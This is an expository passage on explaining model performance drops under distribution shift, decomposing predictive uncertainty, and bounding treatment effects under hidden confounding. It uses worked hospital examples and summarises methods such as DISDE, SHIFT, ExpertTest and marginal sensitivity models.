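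The outcomes alone do not show what caused the change. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible reasons for an outcome shift. A recorded variable may really affect the outcome differently in the new place, the two places may measure or define the outcome differently, or the model may lack a variable that helps predict it.

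### Splitting a drop in performance

With some labelled cases from the new hospital, meaning cases with known outcomes, an analyst can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from the mix of patients and how much from changed relationships. Let R₀(x) be the model's average loss for patients with features x in the training population, and R₁(x) the same in the new one. The loss can be the error rate. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the patients in each population. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this formula:

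E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₀] = (E₁[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + E₁[R₁ − R₀]

The first term on the right is the effect of covariate shift, which changes the mix of patients but keeps the old relationships. The second is the effect of outcome shift, which changes the relationships for the new mix.

Suppose half of the training patients have features x and half have features w, while at the new hospital 70% have features x. The complication risk for patients with x is 0.32 in training and 0.56 at the new hospital. For patients with w, it is 0.10 in both places. The model's predicted risks, 0.32 and 0.10, are both below 0.5, so it predicts "no complication" for everyone, and its error rate equals the average true risk. The error rate rises from 21% to 42.2%. If only the mix of patients had changed, it would have been 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 25.4%. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the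 increase and outcome shift for the other 16.8.

However, the split depends on the order. If the relationships change first, outcome shift accounts for 12 points and covariate shift for 9.2. If the new hospital has patients of a kind absent from training, the analyst can't estimate R₀(x) for them from the data and has to extrapolate to compute the formula.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, address this with a method called DISDE, for distribution shift decomposition. It compares the two relationships only on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to patients who are common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of patients with features x in training and in use, S is proportional to

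p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The change in loss then has three terms:

(E_S[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + E_S[R₁ − R₀] + (E₁[R₁] − E_S[R₁])

The first term is large if the patients common to both places were already harder to predict in training. The second is the outcome shift among those shared patients. The third is large if the model does badly on patients who are common in the new place but rare or absent in training. In the example, S consists of 61% patients with features x and 39% with features w:

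| Way of splitting the 21.2 points | Changed mix | Changed relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 4.4 | 16.8 |
| Change the relationships first | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| DISDE | 2.4 + 4.2 | 14.6 |

All three splits are arithmetically correct and attribute most of the damage to outcome shift. They would be less helpful if the two causes were similar in size.

With many features, analysts cannot simply count each type of patient, so DISDE estimates the shared distribution in steps:

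1. Train a classifier to tell, from features alone, whether a case comes from the training population or the new one.
2. Weight each training case by the estimated probability that it came from the new population, and each new case by the reverse, with an adjustment if the two samples differ in size.
3. Use these weights to average the model's losses in each sample, which gives E_S[R₀] and E_S[R₁].
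4. Subtract to get the three terms.

The classifier's probability resembles a propensity, but it is the probability that a case comes from the new population rather than the probability that a patient received treatment. If the classifier can separate the two populations almost every time, the populations have few comparable cases, as treated and untreated patients do when overlap is poor.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. They trained the model on data from West Virginia and tested it on data from Maryland, deliberately leaving out education, which differs between the two states and affects employment. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE attributed 6.29 percentage points of the drop to outcome shift, and only 0.78 and 1.35 to the two terms for changes in the mix of people, with standard errors of about one point or less.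 When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, without any training data from Maryland, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

This is the hidden-severity example in real data, and adding the missing variable, education, fixed it. But the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it. DISDE indicated a changed relationship but did not identify education as the cause, so an analyst would have had to think of it.

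The two terms for the mix can also be hard to act on. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained the employment model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, then used it on the general population. The third term was the largest, at 5.15 points against 2.03 for the first. They recommend collecting new data on people who were rare in training when the third term is large, but reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reweighting could not help when the training data contained nobody over 25, and in that case the third term was 17.21 points and the others were close to zero. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

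Cai and colleagues used satellite images to show that changing the features a model uses can turn one kind of shift into another. An ordinary network lost about 7.4 points of accuracy on images from later years, all because the mix of features had changed. They also trained a network by a method designed to learn features that look the same in both periods. It lost 7.0 points, but three quarters of that loss came from a change in the relation between features and labels. Making the inputs look alike had hidden the change in them without improving the predictions much.

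DISDE needs enough labelled cases from the new population to measure performance, but fewer than it would take to train a new model. It fails if the two populations have no types of case in common. It compares only two populations at a time, and it works only for losses that are averages over individual cases. Because the outcome-shift term is an average, it can also hide harm. The term is zero if the error rate rises by ten points in a quarter of the shared patients, falls by ten in another quarter and stays the same in the rest.

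### Finding the patients affected

Singh and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT to look for such subgroups. The user chooses a minimum group size and the largest acceptable rise in loss. SHIFT then tests whether covariate shift or outcome shift has raised loss by more than that amount in any group of at least that size.

Searching through many groups will always turn up some that look bad by chance, so the method splits the data in two. It uses one part to estimate losses in both populations and propose a group, such as all patients whose estimated loss rose by more than the limit. It then tests that group on the other part, which wasn't used to choose it.

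If a test finds harm, SHIFT's second stage looks for recorded variables that could explain it. For a covariate shift, it tests whether the harm could arise if only the distribution of a few chosen variables had changed directly. For an outcome shift, it tests whether the new risk could depend only on the old risk and the chosen variables. It flags the variables if the data do not contradict this explanation, so a flag is more likely when data are scarce.

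In one case study, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts readmission from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as the leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently, so the same value meant different things at each, which agreement between models could not have revealed. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for harm from covariate shift was no longer significant.

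The second case study applied a public health insurance model trained in Nebraska to Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 in the group SHIFT identified. Updating the model only for that group, using the demographic variables SHIFT had flagged, raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 after retraining for everybody. The intervals for the two updated models overlap, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update was better.

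SHIFT can miss real harm. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected an outcome shift confined to one subgroup in 56% of trials, while two general tests for changed distributions detected it in 26% and 6%. A hospital therefore could not take a negative result from SHIFT as proof that no group was worse off. SHIFT detected a covariate shift much more often, in 94% of trials.

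SHIFT also searches only recorded variables, so in the severity example it could identify patients with features x as the group at risk, but could not identify severity as the reason.

DISDE and SHIFT compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so neither can directly check an estimated treatment effect. They could show that better nursing has changed the recovery rate at the second hospital if applied only to untreated patients. But they could not reveal confounding by frailty if doctors at both hospitals choose whom to treat in the same way, because the predicted rates could still match the observed ones.

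## Missing context that looks like noise

In the severity example, an unrecorded factor caused errors because one hospital had more severe cases than the other. Even when the distribution doesn't shift, an unrecorded factor makes outcomes look more random than they are.

Take the patients with features x again, and suppose that half of them carry a gene variant that helps recovery. Nobody tests for it, so doctors treat carriers and non-carriers equally often. The recovery rates are:

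| | Carriers | Non-carriers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Untreated | 70% | 10% | 40% |

Carriers make up half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones, so the estimated effect of +0.20 is correct. The forecasts for individual patients are less useful, because the model gives every treated patient a 60% chance of recovery when the true chance is 90% for half of them and 30% for the rest.

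A correct effect at x can also hide differences between patients. The effect would still be +0.20 if the drug raised recovery from 50% to 90% in carriers and left it at 30% in non-carriers.

### How noise becomes explained variation

Write Z for the unrecorded factor. The law of total variance, which earlier split the uncertainty of several models, also splits the spread of outcomes at x:

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z) | x] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])² | x]

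For the treated patients, the left side is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The variance is 0.09 among carriers and 0.21 among non-carriers, for an average of 0.15. Each group's recovery rate differs from the overall rate by 0.3, so the last term is 0.3², or 0.09.

In a model without the gene, all 0.24 is treated as irreducible noise. Once the hospital records the gene, it explains 0.09 and leaves 0.15, some of which another test might explain. As in the severity example, more records don't help and the models' predictions still agree.

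Recording the gene also makes the estimated effect more precise, because sampling error depends on the noise. It reduces the noise variance from 0.24 to 0.15, so 1,000 patients give about the same standard error as 1,600 would if the gene weren't recorded.

Gruber and colleagues use this formula to question the usual two categories of uncertainty. They define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x) and everything else as epistemic. By that definition, the whole 0.24 is aleatoric for a hospital that doesn't record the gene, but 0.09 of it is epistemic for a hospital that does, because that part was bias in the individual forecasts.

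A single noise estimate for a group can be too low for some patients and too high for others. Suppose 10% of a group have a complication, which gives a variance of 0.09. If a fifth of the group have a 40% risk and the rest have a 2.5% risk, the true variance is 0.24 for the high-risk fifth and 0.02 for the rest.

### Faulty tests, clerical errors and lost patients

Gruber and colleagues extend the analysis to measurement error, label noise and missing data. Here is what each would do to the treated patients, whose true recovery rate is 60%:

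| Records | Recovery rate the model learns | Average variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gene recorded correctly | 90% and 30% | 0.15 |
| Gene not recorded | 60% | 0.24 |
| Gene test wrong for 20% of patients | 78% and 42% | 0.21 |
| Gene not recorded, 10% of outcomes wrong | 58% | 0.24 |
| Gene not recorded, some patients lost to follow-up | 73% | 0.20 |

The faulty gene test recovers only about a third of the variation that a perfect one would explain. As a test gets worse, the result approaches that of not testing at all. A model may also attribute some of the gene's influence to other features correlated with it.

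Clerical errors bias the estimate even though they look like pure noise. Suppose clerks record one outcome in ten wrongly, whether or not the patient recovered. The recorded recovery rate is the true rate plus the share of false recoveries minus the share of missed ones, so for treated patients it falls from 0.60 to 0.58 (0.60 + 0.04 − 0.06), and for untreated patients it rises from 0.40 to 0.42. These errors cancel out within a group only if its true rate is 50%. The estimated effect shrinks from +0.20 to +0.16, and collecting more records with the same error rate doesn't correct it.

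In the last row, 90% of patients who recover return for follow-up, but only 50% of the others do, and the hospital discards incomplete records. This raises the apparent recovery rate and lowers the apparent noise. Discarding records would not distort either estimate if, among patients with the same features, whether a record was complete did not depend on the outcome.

More records of the same kind would not fix any of these problems. Gruber and colleagues object to the word "irreducible" partly because it draws attention to sample size and away from decisions about what to record and how well. They also reject the view that a flexible enough neural network leaves no uncertainty about the choice of model, because no network can use a variable that is missing from its data.

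Labels can also depend on an unrecorded factor. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which experts assigned survey respondents' job descriptions to standard occupations. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases, while experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% at one institute and 84% at the other. Some of what looks like random disagreement comes from differences in habits between institutes, and recording who labelled each case would reveal it.

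### Questions that leave something out

A chatbot user who asks "Who won the race?" doesn't say which race, just as the earlier question about the Harry Potter film left out the country. The right answer depends on the missing detail, as it did with the gene, but a chatbot can ask for this one.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate this kind of uncertainty from the rest. Let x be the prompt, Z the user's intent, p the true distribution of answers given the prompt, and q the model's prediction. Under logarithmic loss, the expected loss is

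H(Y | Z, x) + I(Y; Z | x) + KL(p ‖ q)

- H(Y | Z, x) is the residual aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even if the intent is known.
- I(Y; Z | x) is the specification uncertainty, the expected gain from learning the intent.
- KL(p ‖ q) is the epistemic uncertainty, the extra loss from predicting q when the truth is p.

The first two terms add up to the Bayes risk, the loss of the best possible prediction from the prompt alone. In the gene example, a model that predicts a 50% chance of recovery for the treated patients has an expected loss of 1 bit. Of this, 0.675 bits are residual, 0.296 would disappear if the prompt included the gene, and 0.029 come from predicting 50% instead of 60%.

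Each term calls for a different response. If specification uncertainty is high, the system should ask a question. If epistemic uncertainty is high, developers should improve the model. If residual uncertainty is high, neither will help, and the system can only decline to predict.

In earlier methods, Hou and colleagues (2024) and Walha and colleagues (2026) generate several clarified versions of a prompt and compare one model's answers. They call the variation between versions aleatoric and the uncertainty left within each version epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that some of the remaining uncertainty may be real randomness. A perfect model asked about a fair coin toss would still have 1 bit of uncertainty, however clear the question. Calling that bit epistemic would lead developers to try to improve a model that is already perfect. It would be just as wrong to treat uncertainty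 about which race a user meant as the model's ignorance, because training cannot reveal what one user meant.

Prompts and answers alone are not enough to determine the split between specification and residual uncertainty. If half of the recorded answers to a prompt are A and half are B, users may have meant two different things by the prompt, or the answer may be random. A hospital that has never tested for the gene cannot determine the split for its 0.24 either.

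The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, write five possible clarifications of each input, and ensembles of smaller models answered every version. One test used 1,000 text passages, each with and without the words needed to answer a question. Another used 1,971 general-knowledge questions, of which 1,141 were ambiguous. The AUROCs across three ensembles were:

| Score | Detecting incomplete passages | Detecting ambiguous questions | Detecting wrong answers, complete passages | Detecting wrong answers, clear questions |
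|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Epistemic | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Ordinary aleatoric, without clarifications | 0.74–0.77 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.75–0.84 |

The gain is clearest for ambiguous questions, where the ordinary aleatoric score was no better than guessing and the specification score was moderately useful. For incomplete passages, the ordinary score was almost as good as the specification score. With every ensemble, the ordinary score was also better than the residual score at detecting wrong answers, so there is little reason to generate clarifications if the only goal is to catch a system's mistakes. If the generator misses meanings that users have in mind, specification uncertainty also comes out too low.

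Ambiguity can raise or lower ordinary uncertainty scores. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of asking how many levels Pac-Man has, where 256 and 21 are both valid answers, depending on what is counted. An error predictor based on the variety of answers estimated a 73.8% chance of a mistake. But *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often settle on one reading and answer it consistently, which makes their uncertainty look low. The models almost never asked for clarification.

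Answers can also vary because the model lacks the facts. When this inflates an estimate of ambiguity, *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) calls it "epistemic leakage". The paper argues for measuring the spread of interpretations instead of answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), by contrast, treats ambiguity as dependent on the responding model's knowledge.

### When it helps to abstain

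Declining to answer improves accuracy only if a system can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studied when this works in systems that rank or sort cases. Doku writes the outcome as

Y = f(x) + g(x, t) + ε

where f is a stable pattern, g depends on an unobserved context t, such as the time or a person's mood, and ε is noise. Uncertainty is structural if there are too few data to estimate f, and contextual if it comes from g. Contextual uncertainty therefore covers both missing factors and changes over time.

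By the theorem, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy among the remaining cases if and only if no band of cases is more accurate, on average, than the cases with higher confidence.

Doku tested this on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. Two other measures were disagreement among five models and the recency of the ratings. The typical error (root-mean-square) after dropping the least confident predictions was:

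| Test cases | Confidence based on | None dropped | 10% dropped | 25% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Number of ratings | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| New films | Number of ratings | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.062 |
| Later ratings | Number of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings | Recency | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Later ratings | Model disagreement | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Abstaining helped with new users and, slightly, with new films, where the problem was a lack of data. With later ratings, it eventually made things worse if confidence was based on the number of ratings, since someone who had rated hundreds of films may have changed their taste. Adjusting the threshold to recent data didn't help, because the same cases still ranked as most confident. Basing confidence on recency or model disagreement worked better, although neither brought improvement at every step.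 For the same reason, a hospital with 10,000 records of patients with features x would seem well informed if judged by the number of records, even though those records would contain no information about the gene.

Doku also reports success on three online shopping and advertising datasets (RetailRocket, Criteo and Yoochoose) and on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. In MIMIC-IV, a model assigned 35% of 10,000 hospital stays to the right care pathway. Among the 8% of stays where it was most confident, it was right 86% of the time.

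These results support the distinction less than they seem to. On Criteo and Yoochoose, the confidence score was the predicted chance of a purchase or other conversion, so the tests showed that the model could rank sessions by that chance. On MIMIC-IV, the main evidence for structural uncertainty was that abstaining worked, which is what the distinction was supposed to explain. As Doku acknowledges, the evidence that abstaining fails under contextual uncertainty comes mainly from the later MovieLens ratings.

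### What doctors know that the records don't

Sometimes the missing context is already in the room. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for whether experts use information that is absent from the recorded features. If they don't, their decisions should be unrelated to outcomes among cases with the same features. The test, called ExpertTest, works as follows:

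1. Pair up cases with identical or nearly identical features.
2. Swap the experts' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeat this many times.
3. Compare the error rate of the real decisions with the error rates after swapping. If the real decisions are nearly always better, the experts probably know something that the features leave out.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard risk score used nine recorded features. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the two decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in 2. If the doctors had no information beyond those features, each of these 44 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split this lopsided would happen less than once in ten billion tries. Doctors can, for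 example, ask about blood thinners, which the score ignores.

Overall, the doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, compared with 79% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7. But the doctors were being cautious. They sent home only about 1% of the patients who went on to have a serious problem, while the rule would have sent home 27%. Someone comparing only accuracy would have missed the information the doctors added.

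It is harder to tell which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), sorted 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups whose members had identical features, but most groups had only a few patients.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses larger groups, within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome well. If experts' forecasts have covariance c with the outcome in such a group, using them lowers the average squared error by at least 4c², apart from a small approximation error. The factor is 4 because a forecast between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼.

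They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. For 148 of them, all eight algorithms diagnosed a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who didn't have the condition, though they also missed between 7% and 27% of those who did. But the radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they were using information in the image that the algorithms didn't use. A better algorithm might find that information, but no algorithm can tell whether a patient takes blood thinners from nine features that don't include it.

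People and models don't necessarily combine extra information well. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision-maker can be sure of a gain if the model's errors are negatively correlated with their own. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that people's decisions improved more when a model supplied more of the information they lacked.

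### Does the missing factor influence the action?

The estimated effect at x is unbiased only because the gene doesn't influence who gets the drug. Suppose doctors could guess who carried the gene from family history, and treated three in four carriers and one in four non-carriers. With the same recovery rates as before, 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones would recover. The estimated effect would be +0.50 instead of +0.20, and the gene would be a hidden confounder.

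ExpertTest can't establish whether this has happened, because it looks for a link between decisions and outcomes among patients with the same features, and an effective drug also creates such a link. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. They consider this a smaller problem in their emergency-room data, partly because a different specialist usually decides on urgent treatment after admission.

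To find out whether a missing factor influences treatment, the hospital has to ask its doctors how they decide who gets the drug, or assign it at random.

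## Hidden confounding and the limits of data

In the frailty example, a treatment that does nothing appears to raise recovery by 20 percentage points. Even if a hospital has thousands of such records, no analysis of them can expose the error, because they would look the same if the treatment really worked.

### Two worlds with the same records

World A has no hidden confounder. Doctors in effect toss a coin to decide whether to treat each patient with features x, and treatment raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 60%. World B is the frailty example, in which 70% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones recover whether or not they are treated. Doctors there treat three in four robust patients and one in four frail ones.

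For patients with features x, the hospital records only who received treatment and who recovered. That allows four kinds of record:

| Record | Share in World A | Share in World B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.375 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 30% |
| Treated, not recovered | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.375 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.7 = 20% |
| Untreated, recovered | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.125 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.3 = 20% |
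| Untreated, not recovered | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.125 × 0.3 + 0.375 × 0.7 = 30% |

If two worlds produce records with the same distribution, any algorithm run on those records produces outputs with the same distribution. A test that gives a positive result in 90% of samples from World B therefore does so in 90% of samples from World A, and the members of a perfectly trained ensemble agree on +0.20 in both worlds.

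A Bayesian who considered both worlds possible would at least be less confident. If she thought them equally likely beforehand, she would expect an effect of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A million records would not change her odds, and she would need a different kind of data, as with the hidden bit in Young's proof.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The records do rule out some effects. In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, Manski (1990) derived the range of effects that remains possible when one assumes nothing about how doctors choose treatments. The method, which *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains, splits each average into a recorded part and an unseen part, then replaces the unseen part with its lowest and highest possible values.

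Take recovery with treatment. Half of the patients received it, and 60% of them recovered. The other half might all have recovered with treatment, or none of them might have:

- Lowest: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30
- Highest: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80

By the same reasoning, recovery without treatment is between 0.20 and 0.70. The effect therefore lies between 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.4 and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6.

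For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect could be anything from −1 to 1 before anyone looks at the records. The records narrow this to Manski's range, which is always exactly 1 wide, half the original width, and always includes zero. So without some assumption about how doctors choose treatments, no set of records could show that a treatment helps.

### A limit on the hidden influence

Most analysts would accept an assumption somewhere between "no hidden confounding" and "anything is possible". The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, is one such assumption. It limits how strongly hidden factors can affect who gets treated. *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2018) uses this model to bound the treatment effect for patients with given features.

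The model is about odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.75 means odds of 3. Write e(x, y) for the probability that doctors treat a patient with features x who would have outcome y if treated. Nobody can calculate this from the records, because an untreated patient's outcome with treatment never occurred. The model assumes that

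1/Γ ≤ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

and makes the matching assumption about the untreated and Y(0). Γ is the sensitivity parameter. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. At Γ = 2, knowing how a patient would fare could at most double or halve the odds of treatment.

The bounds then follow from a weighted average:

1. A treated patient stands for 1/e(x, y) patients of the same kind, treated or not. Without confounding, each treated patient in the example stands for two.
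2. The assumption limits this weight to between 1/(Γe(x)) + 1 − 1/Γ and Γ/e(x) + 1 − Γ. With e(x) = 0.5 and Γ = 2, the limits are 1.5 and 3.
3. For the highest recovery rate with treatment, give the treated patients who recovered a weight of 3 and the others 1.5. The rate is 0.6 × 3 / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5), or 0.75. Swapping the weights gives the lowest rate, 0.43.
4. For the untreated, the same steps give rates from 0.25 to 0.57.
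5. The effect lies between 0.43 − 0.57 and 0.75 − 0.25, or from about −0.14 to 0.50.

This is an ignorance interval, the range of effects compatible with the distribution of the data and the assumed limit on confounding. The calculation treats the 60% and 40% as exact, but in a real sample each end of the interval also has sampling error.

The bounds that Kallus and colleagues described as the tightest possible can be tightened further. Dorn and Guo (2021) pointed out in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that the weights must also agree with the observed data. Suppose there are 2,000 patients with features x, 1,000 of them treated. In step 3, the 600 who recovered stand for 1,800 patients and the 400 who didn't stand for 600, which makes 2,400 patients instead of 2,000. If the weights must add up to 2,000, those who recovered can have a weight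 of at most 2.33, and the highest recovery rate falls to 0.70.

Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, a group that includes Kallus, accordingly class the earlier bounds as valid but too wide. They give a formula for the sharp bounds, meaning those that exclude every effect the data and the assumption rule out. For the running example, the two methods give:

| Γ | Limits on weights only | Sharp bounds |
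|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 0.38 | 0 to 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.14 to 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.33 to 0.64 | −0.20 to 0.47 |
| No limit | −1 to 1 | −0.40 to 0.60 |

At Γ = 3, the older method allows an effect of 0.64, which Manski's bounds already exclude. The sharp bounds approach Manski's as Γ grows. The older and sharp intervals both first touch zero at Γ = 1.5, because the extreme weights there happen to add up correctly.

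Kallus and colleagues also derived a rule for using the interval. The rule is to recommend treatment if every effect in the interval is beneficial, advise against it if every effect is harmful, and otherwise do whatever the hospital would have done without the data. They proved that this minimises the worst possible loss compared with that default. At Γ = 2, patients with features x would get the default.

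### One confounder, four numbers

The analysis is meant to allow for worlds such as World B, which has a Γ of exactly 1.5, the value at which the interval reaches zero. In World B, half of all patients recover whether or not they receive treatment, and 30% of all patients are treated and recover. Doctors therefore treat 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of those who would recover, and 40% of those who would not. The odds of treatment are 1.5 for the first group and 1/1.5 for the second, compared with 1 for patients with features x in general.

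Yet the odds of treatment are 3 for robust patients and 1/3 for frail ones. Researchers have defined the strength of confounding in several ways, and World B has a different number for each:

| Comparison of treatment odds | World B |
|---|---|
| Patients who would recover, against the average | 1.5 |
| Patients who would recover, against those who would not | 2.25 |
| Robust patients, against the average | 3 |
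| Robust patients, against frail ones | 9 |

Kallus and colleagues use the definition of Γ that gives 1.5. Dorn and Guo define Γ by the hidden confounder itself, which gives 3, and Oprescu and colleagues do the same. An older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum compares two patients with each other rather than one with the average, which gives 2.25 or 9.

The number based on recovery is smaller than the one based on frailty because frailty predicts recovery imperfectly. Of the patients who would recover, 30% are frail, and doctors seldom treat them. In general, grouping patients by potential outcome averages over the hidden factor, so it can never give a larger number than grouping them by the factor itself.

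Mixing the definitions can make a result look more or less robust than it is. Suppose the hospital learns that its finding fails at Γ = 1.5 and asks its doctors whether anything unrecorded could change the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5. A factor that weak would explain the finding only if it almost completely determined who recovers. Frailty is less closely linked to recovery, so it would have to triple the odds of treatment. Comparing published results is also risky if they use different definitions. The running example fails at 2.25 in Rosenbaum's model, which looks more robust than 1.5, but both values come from the same records.

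*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) proves that a marginal limit of √Γ guarantees a Rosenbaum limit of Γ, and that, for models that fit the observed data, a Rosenbaum limit of Γ guarantees a marginal limit of Γ. World B is an extreme case of the first guarantee, since 1.5 is the square root of 2.25 and 3 is the square root of 9.

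### Why noise leaves room for confounding

Changing the weights changes an average only if the outcomes differ. With e(x) = 0.5 and Γ = 2, the weight limits allow the following recovery rates with treatment:

| Recovery among the treated | Possible rate if all were treated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 99% | 98.0% to 99.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

A hidden confounder has to affect the outcome, so it can act only through variation in the outcome that the recorded features leave unexplained. The last row depends on Γ being finite. If some untreated patients would not have recovered with treatment, then patients of that kind never receive it, so their odds of treatment are zero. A finite Γ rules this out, but Manski's bounds allow it and would still permit a rate as low as 50%.

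For numerical outcomes, the width of the interval is proportional to the noise. Dorn and Guo work out a case in which doctors treat half of the patients and the outcome, given the features, follows a normal distribution. At Γ = 2, the average outcome with treatment could be 0.27 standard deviations higher or lower than it appears. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points among patients with the same features, each average could be off by 2.7 points and the effect by 5.5.

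Jesson and colleagues note that hidden confounding appears in a model as unexplained variance, and that without further assumptions nobody can tell how much of that variance it accounts for. The variance of recovery among treated patients is 0.24 in both worlds. In World A, all of it would remain if the hospital recorded frailty. In World B, frailty explains 0.03 of the 0.24, and this eighth of what looks like noise is enough to produce the whole apparent effect.

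Better prediction of outcomes therefore narrows the interval, even if the new feature is unrelated to who gets treated. Before the hospital records the gene from the earlier example, the sharp bounds at Γ = 2 are −0.10 to 0.40. Afterwards they are about 0.08 to 0.38 for both carriers and non-carriers, which excludes zero. Γ now limits only the confounding that remains hidden once the gene is known. Recording a feature may also justify a lower Γ, but it doesn't here because the gene played no part in the doctors' choices.

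### Nobody knows Γ

One objection is that the interval depends on Γ, which the records cannot determine. Records of 60% and 40% are compatible with Γ = 1 and every larger value, so analysts can choose a value that suits the conclusion they want, such as 1.2 for a positive result or 3 for a sceptical one.

An analyst can avoid choosing a strength for the hidden confounding by reporting the strength at which the conclusion fails. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause both smoking and lung cancer. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Jerome Cornfield and others answered in 1959 that, to explain the link, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people thought a gene could do that, so the calculation strengthened the case against cigarettes. But the argument works only when the number is large.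 If a conclusion fails at 1.5, readers have to judge whether doctors' unrecorded impressions matter that much, and in a hospital they easily could.

Another reply is to use the recorded features to judge how strong a hidden factor could be. The analyst estimates each patient's propensity with all the features, then again with one feature removed, and measures how much the odds of treatment change. If the most influential feature changes them by a factor of 1.3, one might argue that a hidden factor is unlikely to change them by as much as 2. But De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, point out that no theorem connects the two numbers, and that they can differ by any amount. In World B, the analyst can't infer how much doctors rely on frailty from how much they rely on age or test results.

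The yardstick can also overstate confounding. In the earlier example of two randomly assigned doctors, who gave the drug to 95% and 5% of their patients, dropping the doctor's name from the records changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 19 but creates no confounding.

*An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports the criticism that when a single Γ applies to everyone, one kind of patient can determine its value. If doctors act almost entirely on unrecorded information for one patient in a hundred, Γ must be huge to account for this, and the interval becomes useless for the other 99. The paper instead limits the average size of the hidden influence, which fits such cases better, but the analyst still has to choose the limit.

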